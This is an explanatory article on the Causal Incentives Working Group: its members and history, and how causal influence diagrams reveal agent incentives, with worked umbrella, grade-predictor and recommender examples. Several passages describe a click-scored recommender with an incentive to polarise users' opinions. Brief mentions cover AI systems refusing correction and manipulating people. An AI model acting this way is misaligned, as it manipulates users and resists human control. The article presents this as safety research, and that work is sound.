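# The Causal Incentives Working Group and its research on incentives and agency

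## What did the group study, and what is a causal influence diagram?

The Causal Incentives Working Group is made up of researchers from Google DeepMind, the University of Oxford, Imperial College London and a few other universities, and its first papers appeared in 2019. The group describes its interest on its website as "using causal models to understand agents and their incentives", with the aim of making AI safe and fair. In their introduction to the group's work, Everitt, Hammond and colleagues describe an agent as a system that acts as if it were trying to steer the world in some direction. Most of the group's work is about what an AI system will be driven to do, given its goal and its surroundings. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an algorithm that picks posts for a user and is scored on clicks. It can raise its score by showing posts that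 suit the user's interests. It may also be able to raise its score by showing polarising posts that shift the user's opinions and make the clicks easier to predict, which its designers do not want.

Safety researchers wanted to answer such questions without looking inside the system, because designers know a system's objective and inputs long before anyone can interpret the trained network. Everitt, Carey and colleagues also warn in *Progress on Causal Influence Diagrams* that training shapes incentives in "subtle and surprising ways". Analysing a diagram of the set-up can reveal a bad incentive before anyone builds the system.

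A causal influence diagram is a causal graph in which some nodes stand for an agent's decisions and others for what the agent is trying to achieve.

### Causal graphs and interventions

A causal graph has one node for each variable and an arrow wherever one variable directly influences another. It contains no loops, so following the arrows never leads back to the starting point. For example, let Rain stand for whether a rain front is on its way, and Forecast for what the radio announces. The front influences the forecast, but the forecast doesn't influence the front, so the graph is Rain → Forecast.

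The graph specifies only the structure. A causal model also needs a rule for each variable, usually a table of probabilities that depend on the variable's direct causes (its parents). Here rain has probability 0.3, and the forecast is right 80% of the time, whether or not it rains. Multiplying the probabilities from these rules gives the probability of each combination. For instance, rain with a forecast of rain has probability 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24. A mistaken forecast of rain has probability 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14, so the total probability of a rain forecast is 0.38. Given a forecast of rain, the probability of rain therefore rises from 0.3 to 0.24/0.38, or about 0.63.

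Now suppose that a prankster takes over the radio station and announces rain every day. This is an intervention, which replaces the rule for Forecast with a constant and leaves all other rules alone. The chance of rain stays at 0.3, so a forced forecast should not change our beliefs about the weather the way an honest one would. Hammond, Everitt and colleagues explain in *Causality: A brief introduction* that the probabilities alone cannot reveal this difference. The same joint probabilities would fit a model with the arrow reversed, in which forcing the forecast would change the weather, and only the direction of the arrow rules that model out. An intervention can also replace a rule with another rule instead of a constant. For example, replacing the forecaster with one who is right 95% of the time is called a soft intervention.

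Counterfactual questions compare what happened with what would have happened if something had been different. To answer them, the group uses a structural causal model, in which every variable is an exact function of its parents and a random noise term, so all randomness comes from the noise. One first updates the noise to match what happened, then makes the intervention, then recomputes the other variables. For example, suppose it rained after a dry forecast, and we want to know what the forecast would have been without the front that brought the rain. If a single noise term decides whether the forecaster errs that day, the forecaster would still have erred, this time by forecasting rain. If independent noise terms decide errors on wet and dry days, the forecast would have been dry with probability 0.8. Both models make the forecaster right 80% of the time under every possible intervention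 on the weather, but they give different answers to the counterfactual question.

In his doctoral thesis, *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, Carey (2024) acknowledges that critics object to questions that mix two incompatible worlds because the answers rest on assumptions that no experiment can test. He still uses such questions because concepts like harm, blame and some forms of fairness seem to require them, and he notes that researchers can often at least bound the answers.

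Another worry is about the choice of variables, which the modeller makes before drawing any arrows. A reader of *Causality: A brief introduction* imagined a sprinkler that should run only when a violet cube is on the lawn. The owner puts down a cube painted in a fine mix of red and blue. It looks violet to a human eye, but the sensor doesn't detect it as violet, so the sprinkler stays off and the grass dies. The reply under the post granted that causality is relative to a frame defined by the variables, and said that the owner and the sensor were measuring two different variables under one name. It added that natural language has the same problem. That is fair, but the modeller still has to choose variables that have the same meaning for all the people and machines involved.

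### When one variable brings no news about another

Much of the group's method depends on d-separation, a rule for determining from the graph when learning one variable can give no information about another. Applying the rule involves checking whether each path between the two variables, whichever way its arrows point, is open or closed given what is already known.

Suppose a newspaper reprints the radio forecast, so that the graph is Rain → Forecast → Newspaper. The newspaper gives information about the weather to someone who missed the broadcast, but adds nothing for someone who heard it. Knowing the middle variable closes the chain, meaning that the variables at its ends give no further information about each other. The same happens when the middle variable is a common cause. Rain influences both the forecast and the puddles in the street, so a forecast of rain is evidence of puddles,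 but it adds nothing once someone has seen whether it is raining.

A variable where two arrows meet head to head is called a collider. By contrast, it is closed by default and opens when one learns its value or the value of something downstream of it. Shachter's *Model Building with Belief Networks and Influence Diagrams* gives the example of a guest who starts sneezing at a friend's house. A cold or a cat allergy could be the cause, and the two are independent before the sneeze. After it, scratches on the furniture point to a cat, which makes the allergy likelier and the cold less likely.

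Two variables are d-separated when every path between them is closed at some point. They are then independent whatever probabilities one attaches to the graph. If a path is open, some probabilities make the variables dependent, but others may not. In an example from Shachter, a player spins two coins and wins a prize if they match. Arrows run from both coins to the prize, yet if the coins are fair, seeing one of them leaves the chance of winning at one half. An arrow therefore only allows for an influence, so leaving one out makes the stronger claim.

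### Decisions, utilities and policies

*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) sorts the nodes of a causal influence diagram into three kinds. Chance nodes are variables in the agent's environment, such as the weather. Decision nodes are variables the agent sets. Utility nodes hold numbers whose sum the agent tries to maximize. The group draws decisions as rectangles and, in most of its papers, utilities as diamonds.

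An arrow from a variable into a decision node means that the agent observes the variable before choosing, though the agent may not use it. Shachter cautions against reading such arrows as a list of what the decision "depends upon", because everything in the diagram bears on a good decision, including variables the agent never sees.

The model gives a rule for every node except the decisions. The rule for the decisions is the policy, which turns what the agent observes into a choice, possibly with some randomness. Adding a policy makes the diagram an ordinary causal model, so one can compute the probability of every outcome. The expected utility is the average utility weighted by those probabilities, and an optimal policy is one that makes it as high as possible. The group's basic prediction is that a well-trained system will follow an optimal policy, though how well a real system fits this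 prediction depends on how close its training came to the optimum.

Labelling a node as a decision is a claim about the world. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues borrow the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between describing a system in physical terms, as a plain causal graph does, and describing it in terms of its goals, as an influence diagram does. In their 2019 paper, the modeller decides which description to use. The group later looked for an experiment that could settle which one applies.

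### An umbrella, worked in full

The weather example can be extended to include a person who must decide whether to take an umbrella. Umbrella is a decision node and Comfort is a utility node. The diagram has four arrows: Rain → Forecast, Forecast → Umbrella, Rain → Comfort and Umbrella → Comfort. Taking the umbrella has a utility of 70 in rain and 80 in dry weather, when it is a nuisance. Leaving it at home has a utility of 0 in rain and 100 in dry weather. Shachter draws a diagram of the same shape for a traveller who chooses a holiday activity after hearing a long-range forecast.

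| Weather | Forecast | Probability | Comfort with umbrella | Comfort without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | Rain | 0.24 | 70 | 0 |
| Rain | Dry | 0.06 | 70 | 0 |
| Dry | Rain | 0.14 | 80 | 100 |
| Dry | Dry | 0.56 | 80 | 100 |

Without the arrow from Forecast to Umbrella, the person doesn't hear the forecast before leaving the house, so only two fixed choices remain. Always taking the umbrella yields 0.3 × 70 + 0.7 × 80 = 77, and always leaving it yields 0.7 × 100 = 70, so taking it is the best choice.

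With the arrow restored, the person can base the choice on the forecast. After a forecast of rain, the chance of rain is about 0.63, and expected utility is roughly 74 with the umbrella and 37 without it. After a dry forecast, the chance of rain falls to about 0.10, and expected utility is roughly 79 with the umbrella and 90 without it. Following the forecast is therefore optimal, with an expected utility of 0.24 × 70 + 0.06 × 0 + 0.14 × 80 + 0.56 × 100 = 84. Doing the opposite yields 63.

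The forecast is worth 84 − 77 = 7 to this person, which decision analysts call its value of information. Seeing the weather itself would be worth more, since the person would then get 70 on every wet day and 100 on every dry one, for an average of 91. If the person could see the weather, the forecast would be worth nothing, which d-separation shows without any arithmetic. Apart from its effect on the choice, the forecast is related to comfort only through their common cause, the rain, and knowing the rain blocks that path.

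Now suppose the prankster returns to the radio station and announces dry weather every day. If the person doesn't know and keeps following the forecast, they leave the umbrella at home and expected utility drops to 70. If they learn of the prank in time to change their policy, they take the umbrella every day and expected utility is 77. The effect of an intervention on a system with an agent in it therefore depends on whether the agent can adapt. The group later added mechanism variables, which represent the rules themselves, to distinguish the two cases.

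### Where the parts come from

Influence diagrams come from decision analysis, the discipline that helps people and firms choose under uncertainty. Ronald Howard and James Matheson date the invention to the mid-1970s in *Influence Diagram Retrospective* (2005), while Horvitz puts it in the late 1970s in *From the Guest Editor* (2005). Horvitz recounts that the original manuscript circulated as a technical report of 1981 and reached a journal only in 2005. Before influence diagrams, analysts worked mostly with decision trees, which need a branch for every course that events might take. A tree for the umbrella problem has eight leaves, while the diagram has four nodes, and each further two-valued variable can double the tree but adds only one node to the diagram. Howard and Matheson also wanted a form that clients could read. In *Influence Diagrams* (2005), the reprint of the 1981 report, they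 complain that mathematical notation communicates poorly with most people.

Shachter gives an example where a diagram would have saved money. For years, the accepted model of bidding for contracts had a hidden assumption that once a firm knows its own bid, its competitors' bids give no further information about what the contract is worth. In a graph of the model, this assumption appears as an arrow in the wrong place. Oil companies overpaid by many millions of dollars for Gulf Coast leases before three analysts found the error in 1971.

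An ordinary influence diagram is only partly causal. As Carey explains, it describes what the agent's decisions bring about, but the arrows among the other variables only have to represent the probabilities correctly. You could reverse the arrow between Rain and Forecast in the umbrella diagram, adjust the tables, and still get 77 and 84. The reversed diagram would still work for the person with the umbrella, but it would lead to wrong answers about the prankster.

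The remedy came from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, whose work on causal models gives the arrows their causal meaning and provides a formal treatment of interventions and structural models for counterfactuals. In *Decision-Theoretic Foundations for Causal Reasoning*, Heckerman and Shachter (1995) showed how a special class of influence diagrams relates to Pearl's account of cause and effect. The model that the group uses most is a structural causal model with decision and utility nodes. As Everitt, Carey and colleagues acknowledge, it goes back to a 2002 paper by the statistician Philip Dawid, who called it a functional influence diagram. Dawid (2014) preferred a simpler approach, a small extension of standard statistics that uses neither deterministic functions nor variables for what would have happened. The group kept both the functions and the variables because some of its definitions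 of incentives compare actual with hypothetical outcomes.

The group differs from this earlier work mainly in how it uses the diagram. Howard and Matheson drew influence diagrams to help a person make good decisions. Everitt, Carey and colleagues "invert the perspective" by taking a machine learning system's objective and environment as given and using the diagram to predict what the system will do.

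## How did the working group form, and who was in it?

The first paper on incentives in causal influence diagrams came out in February 2019, nearly two years before the working group formed. Tom Everitt, Pedro Ortega, Elizabeth Barnes and Shane Legg wrote it at DeepMind, which Legg had co-founded. Everitt had come from the Australian National University, where the AI theorist Marcus Hutter supervised his doctorate. In a seminar biography, Everitt (2022) calls his thesis the first to deal entirely with the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human-level abilities in all areas.

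Some later members were already involved. In the September 2019 version of the paper, Everitt and colleagues thank 18 people for discussions or for reading drafts. Six of the 18, including Ryan Carey, Eric Langlois and James Fox, wrote papers that the group later listed as its own.

### From discussions at Oxford to a named group

Carey worked at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford, which was led by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. He had trained as a doctor in Australia and taken a master's degree in bioinformatics before moving into AI safety, where he spent time at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California and at OpenAI. According to his CV, he joined FHI as a research fellow in November 2018 and led its AI safety team from 2019. He had already published a paper on whether a system that tries to learn what people want might still refuse their corrections. This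 is a question about incentives, though he did not yet have causal influence diagrams to express it.

In the acknowledgements of his thesis, Carey recalls talking with Everitt at FHI in 2019 about Judea Pearl's causal models and how "they might speak to problems in AI safety". He doesn't say whether these conversations came before or after the February paper, so his account doesn't show who had the idea first. With these conversations, the work stopped being DeepMind's alone. In the same year Carey gave two talks for DeepMind, one at its safety seminar and one at a workshop in Iceland. Both were titled *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, as was a paper he wrote with Langlois, Everitt and Legg.

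The Future of Humanity Institute later announced that Carey and Everitt had founded a working group in late 2020 with other researchers from Oxford and the University of Toronto. Langlois was the member from Toronto. Carey gives 2021 as the starting year in his CV, which may only mean that they agreed to form the group in late 2020 and began running it the next year.

In its announcement, the institute credited the group with four papers since its formation. Two of them were for a conference held in February 2021, so much of the research must have been done before the group had a name. The first of the four, *Agent Incentives*, replaced both the February 2019 paper and *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*. Its authors (Everitt, Carey, Langlois, Ortega and Legg) had each worked on at least one of those earlier papers, so the group seems to have been a collaboration that was already producing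 papers when it was named.

### Doctoral students and their supervisors

Everitt and his co-authors called their 2019 paper "Part I" and promised a second part on diagrams with several decisions and several agents. The group's list of papers contains no Part II. Carey later worked with Everitt and Chris van Merwijk on diagrams with several decisions, and two Oxford doctoral students in computer science, James Fox and Lewis Hammond, worked on diagrams with several agents.

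In his doctoral thesis, *Causality and Strategic Reasoning*, Fox (2024) names Alessandro Abate and Michael Wooldridge as his supervisors. He separately thanks Everitt for taking a chance on him and for "countless hours" of debate about causality, agency and philosophy. Fox dates the start of his doctorate to the pandemic, so he was already reading or discussing Everitt's drafts before he started it. He credits Hammond as an equal first author of much of the work in the thesis.

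Hammond's supervisors were probably Abate and Wooldridge, who co-wrote all three of his papers on the group's list, but his University of Oxford profile page, *Lewis Hammond*, does not name a supervisor. The page shows that he was affiliated with FHI as a doctoral student and was research director of the Cooperative AI Foundation, which works on cooperation among AI systems.

Carey began a doctorate in Oxford's statistics department in 2020. His supervisor was Robin Evans, who works on graphical models of cause and effect. Evans commented on all of Carey's projects, by Carey's account, but is not an author of any paper on the group's list. From July to October 2022, after his post at FHI ended, Carey was also a research intern at DeepMind.

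At Imperial College London, people joined the group through a doctoral centre for safe and trusted AI. According to Imperial, Matt MacDermott was a student there under Francesco Belardinelli, and he named the working group on his staff page. Francis Rhys Ward belonged to the same centre. Before joining it, he had studied mathematics and AI and worked on medical AI and particle physics. His student profile, the Safe and Trusted AI CDT's *Francis Rhys Ward*, also mentions a summer fellowship at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research non-profit, on the incentives that AI agents may have to manipulate people and one another. Ward doesn't name his supervisors in the profile, but Belardinelli and Francesca Toni, also a professor at Imperial, co-wrote both of his papers on the group's list, so they probably supervised him.

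Everitt was the link between the two universities. He wrote papers with all of these students, though he did not formally supervise any of them.

### The members in July 2023

The fullest record of membership is the opening slide of *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AI*, a tutorial that Carey, Fox and Everitt (2023) gave at the conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence (UAI). It shows 13 people, of whom five were at Oxford, two at Imperial, two at Google DeepMind and one at each of four other universities.

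The table shows how many papers each of these people had on the Causal Incentives Working Group website in April 2025. The site then listed 20 papers, including two early ones marked as superseded.

| Member | Affiliation in July 2023 | Papers on the group's list |
|---|---|---|
| Tom Everitt | Google DeepMind | 18 |
| Ryan Carey | Oxford | 8 |
| James Fox | Oxford | 4 |
| Matt MacDermott | Imperial | 4 |
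| Lewis Hammond | Oxford | 3 |
| Jon Richens | Google DeepMind | 3 |
| Francis Rhys Ward | Imperial | 2 |
| Reuben Adams | University College London | 0 |
| Sebastian Benthall | New York University | 0 |
| Damiano Fornasiere | University of Barcelona | 0 |
| David Hyland | Oxford | 0 |
| Milad Kazemi | King's College London | 0 |
| Shreshth Malik | Oxford | 0 |

Everitt is an author of all but two of the papers. Richens and two colleagues wrote one of those two, on the harm an agent causes. Fox, MacDermott, Hammond and three Oxford researchers wrote the other, on games in which agents forget what they knew. Carey has the second most papers, though far fewer than Everitt, and nobody else has more than four.

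Six of the 13 have no papers on the list, though they may have contributed in other ways. Benthall and Kazemi, for instance, helped write the group's blog posts, and Hyland worked in the same Oxford research group as Fox.

The 20 papers have 26 authors in total, 19 of whom are not on the slide. Some of these are DeepMind researchers, such as Legg, Victoria Krakovna, Ramana Kumar and Zachary Kenton, who each wrote at least one paper with Everitt. Abate, Wooldridge, Belardinelli and Toni are also missing, although Abate and Wooldridge each co-wrote four of the papers, as many as Fox. Langlois, an early member, was no longer listed by 2023. The group evidently counted regular participants as members, and supervisors and occasional co-authors as collaborators.

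### How the group worked

The group calls itself "a collection of researchers", and its site lists no legal body, office or staff of its own. The site is a plain page on GitHub, a service for sharing code, with short summaries of the papers. A note at the bottom invites anyone working on a related topic to write to Everitt if they "would like to join our meetings". The site has no application form and lists no requirement beyond a shared interest.

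The Causal Incentives Working Group recommended a reading list for newcomers who wanted to prepare. It starts with Pearl's popular book *The Book of Why*, moves on to an introductory textbook, and ends with Pearl's *Causality*, where the group considers chapters 1, 3 and 7 the most important. The list also includes books on the dangers of advanced AI, such as Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, and two online courses on AI safety. This suggests that the group expected newcomers to know either causality or AI safety, but not both.

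The members also shared software. PyCID is a free Python library that Fox, Everitt, Carey, Langlois, Abate and Wooldridge built on pgmpy, a library for probabilistic graphs, and presented at the 2021 SciPy conference on scientific computing. A user enters the nodes, arrows and probability tables of a diagram, such as the one for the umbrella, and the library can then find the best policy. If there are several agents, it looks for an equilibrium, a set of policies in which no agent can do better by changing only its own. An appendix to Fox's thesis has instructions for building and solving such diagrams. The group also made a package for drawing influence diagrams in LaTeX, the typesetting system most researchers in the field use, which helps to explain why its diagrams look alike across papers.

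In 2023 the members wrote a series of blog posts, *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AGI*, to explain to other safety researchers how the papers fit together. They published it on the Alignment Forum, an AI safety research website, and signed the posts as "representing the Causal Incentives Working Group". The list of names changed from post to post. Six people from Google DeepMind, Oxford, Imperial and New York University, including Everitt and Fox, wrote the fourth post, *Incentives from a causal perspective*.

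The series accompanied the tutorial at UAI, where Everitt covered causality and how agents cope with changed conditions, Carey covered fairness, manipulation and human control, and Fox covered the nature of agents and settings with several agents. Several slides had a header restricting them to DeepMind's full-time employees, presumably left over from an internal talk. Everitt had given a talk on the same themes at University College London in August 2022, in a seminar series that DeepMind ran with the university.

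### Who paid for it

The documented funding went to individuals. Carey thanks Open Philanthropy, an American grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving, for "the generous funding that made my studies possible". FHI also employed him until July 2022, well into his doctorate. Google DeepMind employed Everitt and Richens.

Fox, MacDermott and Ward were students at centres for doctoral training, British university programmes that admit doctoral students in yearly cohorts and are funded largely by public research money. Fox does not thank any funder by name in his thesis.

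Since the students had their own funding and DeepMind paid Everitt's salary, the group could run for years on very little money. It also had no positions to offer anyone who finished a doctorate.

### The group since 2024

Fox and Carey both submitted their theses in 2024. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge, June 2024) lists the London Initiative for Safe AI as Fox's second affiliation, alongside Oxford. Ward finished his doctorate on deception by AI and went on to direct Arrow, a new safety non-profit in London, according to MATS's *Francis Rhys Ward (Rhys)*.

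On his Bluesky profile in November 2025, Everitt (2025) described himself as a safety researcher at Google DeepMind who was "leading" the group. In posts that year, he announced one paper on whether language models use their full abilities when pursuing a goal, and another on whether capable agents must have a model of their world.

In December 2025, Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* listed the group among Google DeepMind's safety teams, next to those for interpretability and for assessing risks from the lab's most advanced models. The reviewers warn that they spent only about two hours on each entry and are not specialists in most of what they cover, so this is weak evidence that the group had formally joined DeepMind. In 2022 Everitt had said that he led "a small team on causal approaches to AGI safety" at DeepMind, and that team is easy to confuse with the wider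 group. The entry might also accurately describe what remained of the group after the students left, since Everitt and Richens were the two members DeepMind employed.

There are few signs that the group was active in 2026. On the forum where he posts, Richens was describing himself in May 2026 as a research scientist on Google DeepMind's alignment team, with no mention of the group. NetAtlas, a service that indexes websites, has a copy of the group's site dated March 2026, and the newest paper at the top is from 2024. The March date may not be reliable, because NetAtlas also gives a January 2026 date to an older version of the page, from before that paper.

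An outdated website would be weak evidence that the group has ended. In April 2025 the site already lacked a paper on measuring goal-directedness that Everitt had presented at the NeurIPS conference the previous December, even though he was still working. The group does not appear to have announced in 2026 whether it is continuing or has ended.

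## How can a diagram show what an agent has an incentive to do?

The group's main tools come from *Agent Incentives*, published in 2021 at AAAI, an AI conference. The paper deals with an agent that makes a single decision, and defines four properties that any other variable in the diagram may have. These properties concern what the agent would like to know (value of information), what its decision reacts to (response incentives), what it would like to influence (value of control), and what it can influence to its benefit (instrumental control incentives).

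Whether a variable has one of these properties depends on the probabilities and utilities, which a designer often doesn't know. Everitt and colleagues therefore pair each definition with a graphical criterion. A diagram admits an incentive if at least one model with the same arrows has it. If the diagram doesn't admit the incentive, the designer can rule it out for any probabilities and utilities.

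Below, D is the decision, X is another variable, U is the sum of the utilities and E[U] is its expected value. V* is the expected utility of an optimal policy, which was 84 in the umbrella example.

### Value of information

A variable has value of information if observing it before the decision raises the best attainable expected utility. The definition compares two versions of a model, which differ only in whether there is an arrow from X to D:

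V*(with X → D) > V*(without X → D)

For the forecast in the umbrella example, this is 84 > 77. X must not be downstream of the decision, because the extra arrow would then create a loop. The definition also covers variables that the agent can't currently observe. Decision analysts call an observation the agent already has "material" if losing it would lower V*. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey of the wider field, presents value of information as the extension of materiality to unobserved variables.

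The graphical criterion for value of information is a d-separation test. If X is d-separated from every utility node downstream of the decision D, given D and the agent's other observations, then X has no value of information in any model with that diagram. Otherwise, the diagram admits value of information for X, meaning X has it in at least one such model. Utility nodes that aren't downstream of D are excluded because the decision can't change them.

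In their 2019 paper, Everitt and colleagues illustrate the test with a fitness app. The app recommends a daily calorie intake, and the best recommendation depends on how active the user is. The app can't measure activity, but it has a step count and an estimate of walking distance computed from that count. Activity has value of information, and so does the step count, because it is evidence of activity. The distance estimate has none, because its only path to activity is blocked once the step count is known.

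Soundness is the easier half of the proof. If X is d-separated from the relevant utilities, then for any decision and any values of the other observations, learning X does not change the expected utility. The best choice without X is therefore still best with it, so the agent loses nothing by ignoring X. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that two earlier teams had already proved this half for variables the agent observes.

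Proving completeness means showing that, for every diagram that fails to rule out value of information, some choice of probabilities and utilities makes observing X useful. Suppose a chain of arrows leads from X to a utility node. Let X be a fair coin, let every variable on the chain copy it, and let the utility be 1 if the decision matches the coin and 0 otherwise. Observing X then raises expected utility from ½ to 1.

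The open path may instead run through a collider that the agent observes. Suppose the utility depends on whether the agent correctly guesses a hidden coin, and the agent sees only whether that coin landed the same way up as another coin, X. That observation alone doesn't help the agent guess. If the agent also sees X, it can guess correctly every time, so X is valuable even though it has no influence on the utility. The full proof combines these two constructions to handle longer paths.

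The result shows that value of information is possible, but not how large it is. In the umbrella example, suppose the forecast is right with probability a. Following it yields 56 + 35a, while always taking the umbrella yields 77. A forecast that is right 60% of the time is therefore worth nothing, although it is evidence about the weather. One that is right 80% of the time is worth 7, and a perfect one is worth 14. The diagram is the same in all three cases. The other criteria have the same limit. In the blog post on incentives, Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that graphical analysis can only make a yes-or-no distinction, and they leave a finer analysis to future work.

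### The minimal reduction and response incentives

The test for value of information also shows which arrows into the decision an optimal policy can ignore. Deleting all of them gives the minimal reduction of the diagram. In the fitness example, this removes the arrow from the distance estimate to the recommendation but keeps the one from the step count.

The criterion makes it safe to delete several arrows at once, even though two observations can each be unnecessary only because the other is available. For example, someone who can read two accurate thermometers in the same room may be able to do without either one, but not without both. The criterion keeps both arrows in this case, because the room temperature is a common cause of the two readings and seeing one reading doesn't close the path through the temperature to the other. The general guarantee is the intersection property of d-separation.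 If each of two observations is d-separated from the utility given the other, the two together are d-separated from it as well.

The minimal reduction is needed for the response incentive, a concept that Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, introduced. A variable has a response incentive if every optimal policy makes the decision respond to changes in it. Write D(ε) for the decision when the noise terms in the model take the values ε, and D(x, ε) for the decision under the same noise when someone sets X to x from outside. Then X has a response incentive if

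for every optimal policy there are some x and ε with D(x, ε) ≠ D(ε).

The words "every optimal policy" matter because an agent could let its decision depend on something irrelevant without doing any worse. For example, it could choose between two equally good options according to the day of the week. Such a policy is optimal, but the agent's goal gives it no reason to prefer that policy to one that ignores the day.

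The intervention on X happens after the agent has chosen its policy. In the umbrella example, a listener who doesn't know about the prankster still follows the radio, so the decision responds to the forecast. Because the weather influences the forecast, the decision also responds to the weather, which the listener never sees.

A diagram admits a response incentive on a variable X exactly when its minimal reduction contains a directed path from X to the decision D, meaning a path that follows the arrows. If there is no such path, some optimal policy uses only the observations that the reduction keeps. X influences none of them, so the decision never responds to X under that policy. If there is such a path, it goes through an observation W that the reduction kept, so there is a model in which every optimal policy must use W. X can then be made a switch that is normally on and blanks out W when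 turned off. Turning it off changes the decision in some cases under every optimal policy.

### Value of control and instrumental control incentives

Value of control is the counterpart of value of information. A variable has it if the agent could do better by choosing the rule that governs the variable as well as its own policy. Let g be a new rule for X, which may use the same inputs as the old one. Then X has value of control if

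the maximum of E[U] over π and g > the maximum of E[U] over π alone,

where π is the agent's policy. If the umbrella owner could replace the radio forecaster with one who is always right, expected utility would rise from 84 to 91. If the owner could stop the rain, it would rise to 100. The forecast and the weather both have value of control, for different reasons. Controlling the forecast provides better information, while controlling the weather changes comfort directly.

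The criterion for value of control is a directed path from X to a utility node in the minimal reduction. Suppose the umbrella owner also reads a newspaper that reprints the radio forecast. In the full diagram, the only path from the newspaper to comfort runs through the umbrella decision. The minimal reduction deletes the arrow from the newspaper to that decision, so no path remains. Controlling the newspaper therefore has no value for someone who has heard the radio.

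The proof of soundness relies on the fact that the diagram and its reduction stay the same whatever rule g the agent gives to X. Some optimal policy under g therefore uses only the observations that the reduction keeps. If the reduction contains no path from X to utility, X has no effect on utility under that policy. The same policy would do equally well with the old rule, so the agent gains nothing by controlling X. Conversely, when there is a path that avoids the decision, one can build a model in which the old rule always sets X to 0 and utility equals X, so the agent gains by setting X to 1. When the path runs through the decision, the old rule for X can spoil a useful observation and the new rule can restore it.

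Neither the forecast nor the rain is within the umbrella owner's power. An instrumental control incentive is present only where the agent can gain utility by influencing X through its own decision. Write X(d) for the value X would have taken if the decision had been d. Write U(X(d)) for the utility if X took that value while the decision itself stayed as it was and other variables followed from these. There is an instrumental control incentive on X if

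for every optimal policy there are some observations o and some alternative decision d with E[U(X(d)) | o] ≠ E[U | o],

where the observations o must have a positive probability. The blog post explains this with an agent that has two copies of its decision. One copy influences the world only through X, and the other influences it in all other ways. If changing the first copy changes the agent's utility, X has an instrumental control incentive.

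A diagram admits such an incentive exactly when it has a directed path from D to X and on to a utility node. Carey and colleagues prove both directions. If no directed path leads from D to X, then X(d) is the same for every d, so replacing X with X(d) changes nothing. If none leads from X to a utility node, changing X doesn't affect utility. Conversely, suppose there is a path D → … → X → … → U. Let each variable after D on the path copy the one before it, and set all other variables to 0. The only optimal decision is then 1, which gives a utility of 1. If X instead took the value it would have had under decision 0, the utility would drop to 0.

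The definition requires only that the two expected utilities differ, so it also covers variables through which the decision lowers utility, such as the annoyance caused by an otherwise profitable advert. The agent tolerates this effect rather than seeking it, which is one reason the group later defined intention separately.

### The grade predictor

*Agent Incentives* applies the four criteria to a university that uses a model to predict how applicants will do if it admits them. The university wants accurate predictions but doesn't want the model to treat applicants differently because of their race or gender. The decision node is the predicted grade and the utility node is the accuracy of the prediction.

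In the diagram, race influences which high school a student attends, the high school influences the student's education, and education influences the grade. The grade and the predicted grade determine accuracy. The model's inputs are the high school and the student's gender, so each has an arrow to the predicted grade. Gender has no other arrows. The table shows which incentives the diagram admits.

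| Variable | Value of information | Response incentive | Value of control | Instrumental control incentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | No | No | No | No |
| Race | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| High school | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Education | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Grade | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Accuracy | Not defined | No | Yes | Yes |

Gender fails the first test because no open path connects it to accuracy once the high school and the predicted grade are known. The minimal reduction therefore deletes the arrow from gender to the predicted grade, which leaves gender with no outgoing arrows. The arrow from high school stays because high school is evidence about education, and thus about the grade.

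Education and the grade would be useful to know, but the model's prediction can't respond to them because the model can't see them or anything they influence. Both have value of control because the model would be more accurate if it could make grades more uniform. It can't, because its prediction influences only accuracy.

Race tells a predictor nothing more about the grade once it has the high school, so race has no value of information. There is still a response incentive on race, because race influences the high school and an accurate predictor must use the high school. The model can therefore have an incentive to treat applicants differently by race even if it never sees race and wouldn't predict more accurately if it did.

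Carey and colleagues connect response incentives to counterfactual fairness, which Matt Kusner and three co-authors proposed in 2017. A policy is counterfactually fair if the decision about a person would have had the same probabilities had that person's protected attribute been different, with the person's other background factors held fixed. Carey and colleagues prove that some optimal policy is counterfactually fair with respect to an attribute if and only if the attribute has no response incentive. Gender has no response incentive in the university example, so the university can have an accurate predictor that ignores it. Training might not find that predictor, though, because a model could depend unfairly on gender and still be optimal.

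The 2020 paper also proposes a weaker test, under which an attribute is a concern only if it has both a response incentive and value of information. Its example is a system that estimates the risk of car accidents from a driver's address and marital status. Race influences where people live, and the address affects how many accidents are recorded but not how many happen. Race adds nothing to the prediction once the address is known, so it has no value of information, and there is no incentive for unfairness under the combined test. But the system would rate drivers as riskier because accidents in their neighbourhood are more likely to be recorded, which many people would think unfair. Which test is right depends on whether the address is a legitimate reason for the decision. Other researchers have tried to settle such questions by marking individual paths in the graph as fair or unfair, and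 Carey and colleagues left a version of response incentives for single paths to future work.

### The content recommender

The second diagram in *Agent Incentives* formally represents the algorithm that picks posts and is scored on clicks. The algorithm uses a model of the user's original opinions to decide which posts to show. The posts and the original opinions influence the user's later opinions. The utility is the number of clicks, which depends on the posts and the later opinions.

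The model of the user's opinions has value of information because it is evidence about the original opinions, which influence the user's later opinions and therefore the clicks. The model also has a response incentive, as do the original opinions, which affect the decision through the model. The algorithm would gain from controlling either variable, for example by having a more accurate model, but it chooses posts too late to influence them.

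The posts affect the later opinions, so the algorithm can't respond to those opinions when choosing posts. But the later opinions are on a path from the decision to the clicks, so the diagram allows an instrumental control incentive on them, meaning the algorithm could have reason to influence them to get more clicks. Deleting the arrow from the later opinions to the utility would remove this incentive. One way to do that is to score the algorithm on clicks predicted from the original opinions.

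As a numerical example of the formula, suppose a moderate user gives 5 clicks to balanced posts and 4 to polarising ones, while a radicalised user gives 3 and 7. Balanced posts leave the user moderate and polarising posts radicalise them, so the optimal choice is to show polarising posts, which get 7 clicks. Now suppose the algorithm shows polarising posts, but the user's opinions stay as they would have been with balanced ones. The polarising posts then get only 4 clicks, fewer than the 5 that balanced posts would get. The difference between 7 and 4 arises entirely from the change in the user's opinions, so there is an instrumental control incentive on those opinions.

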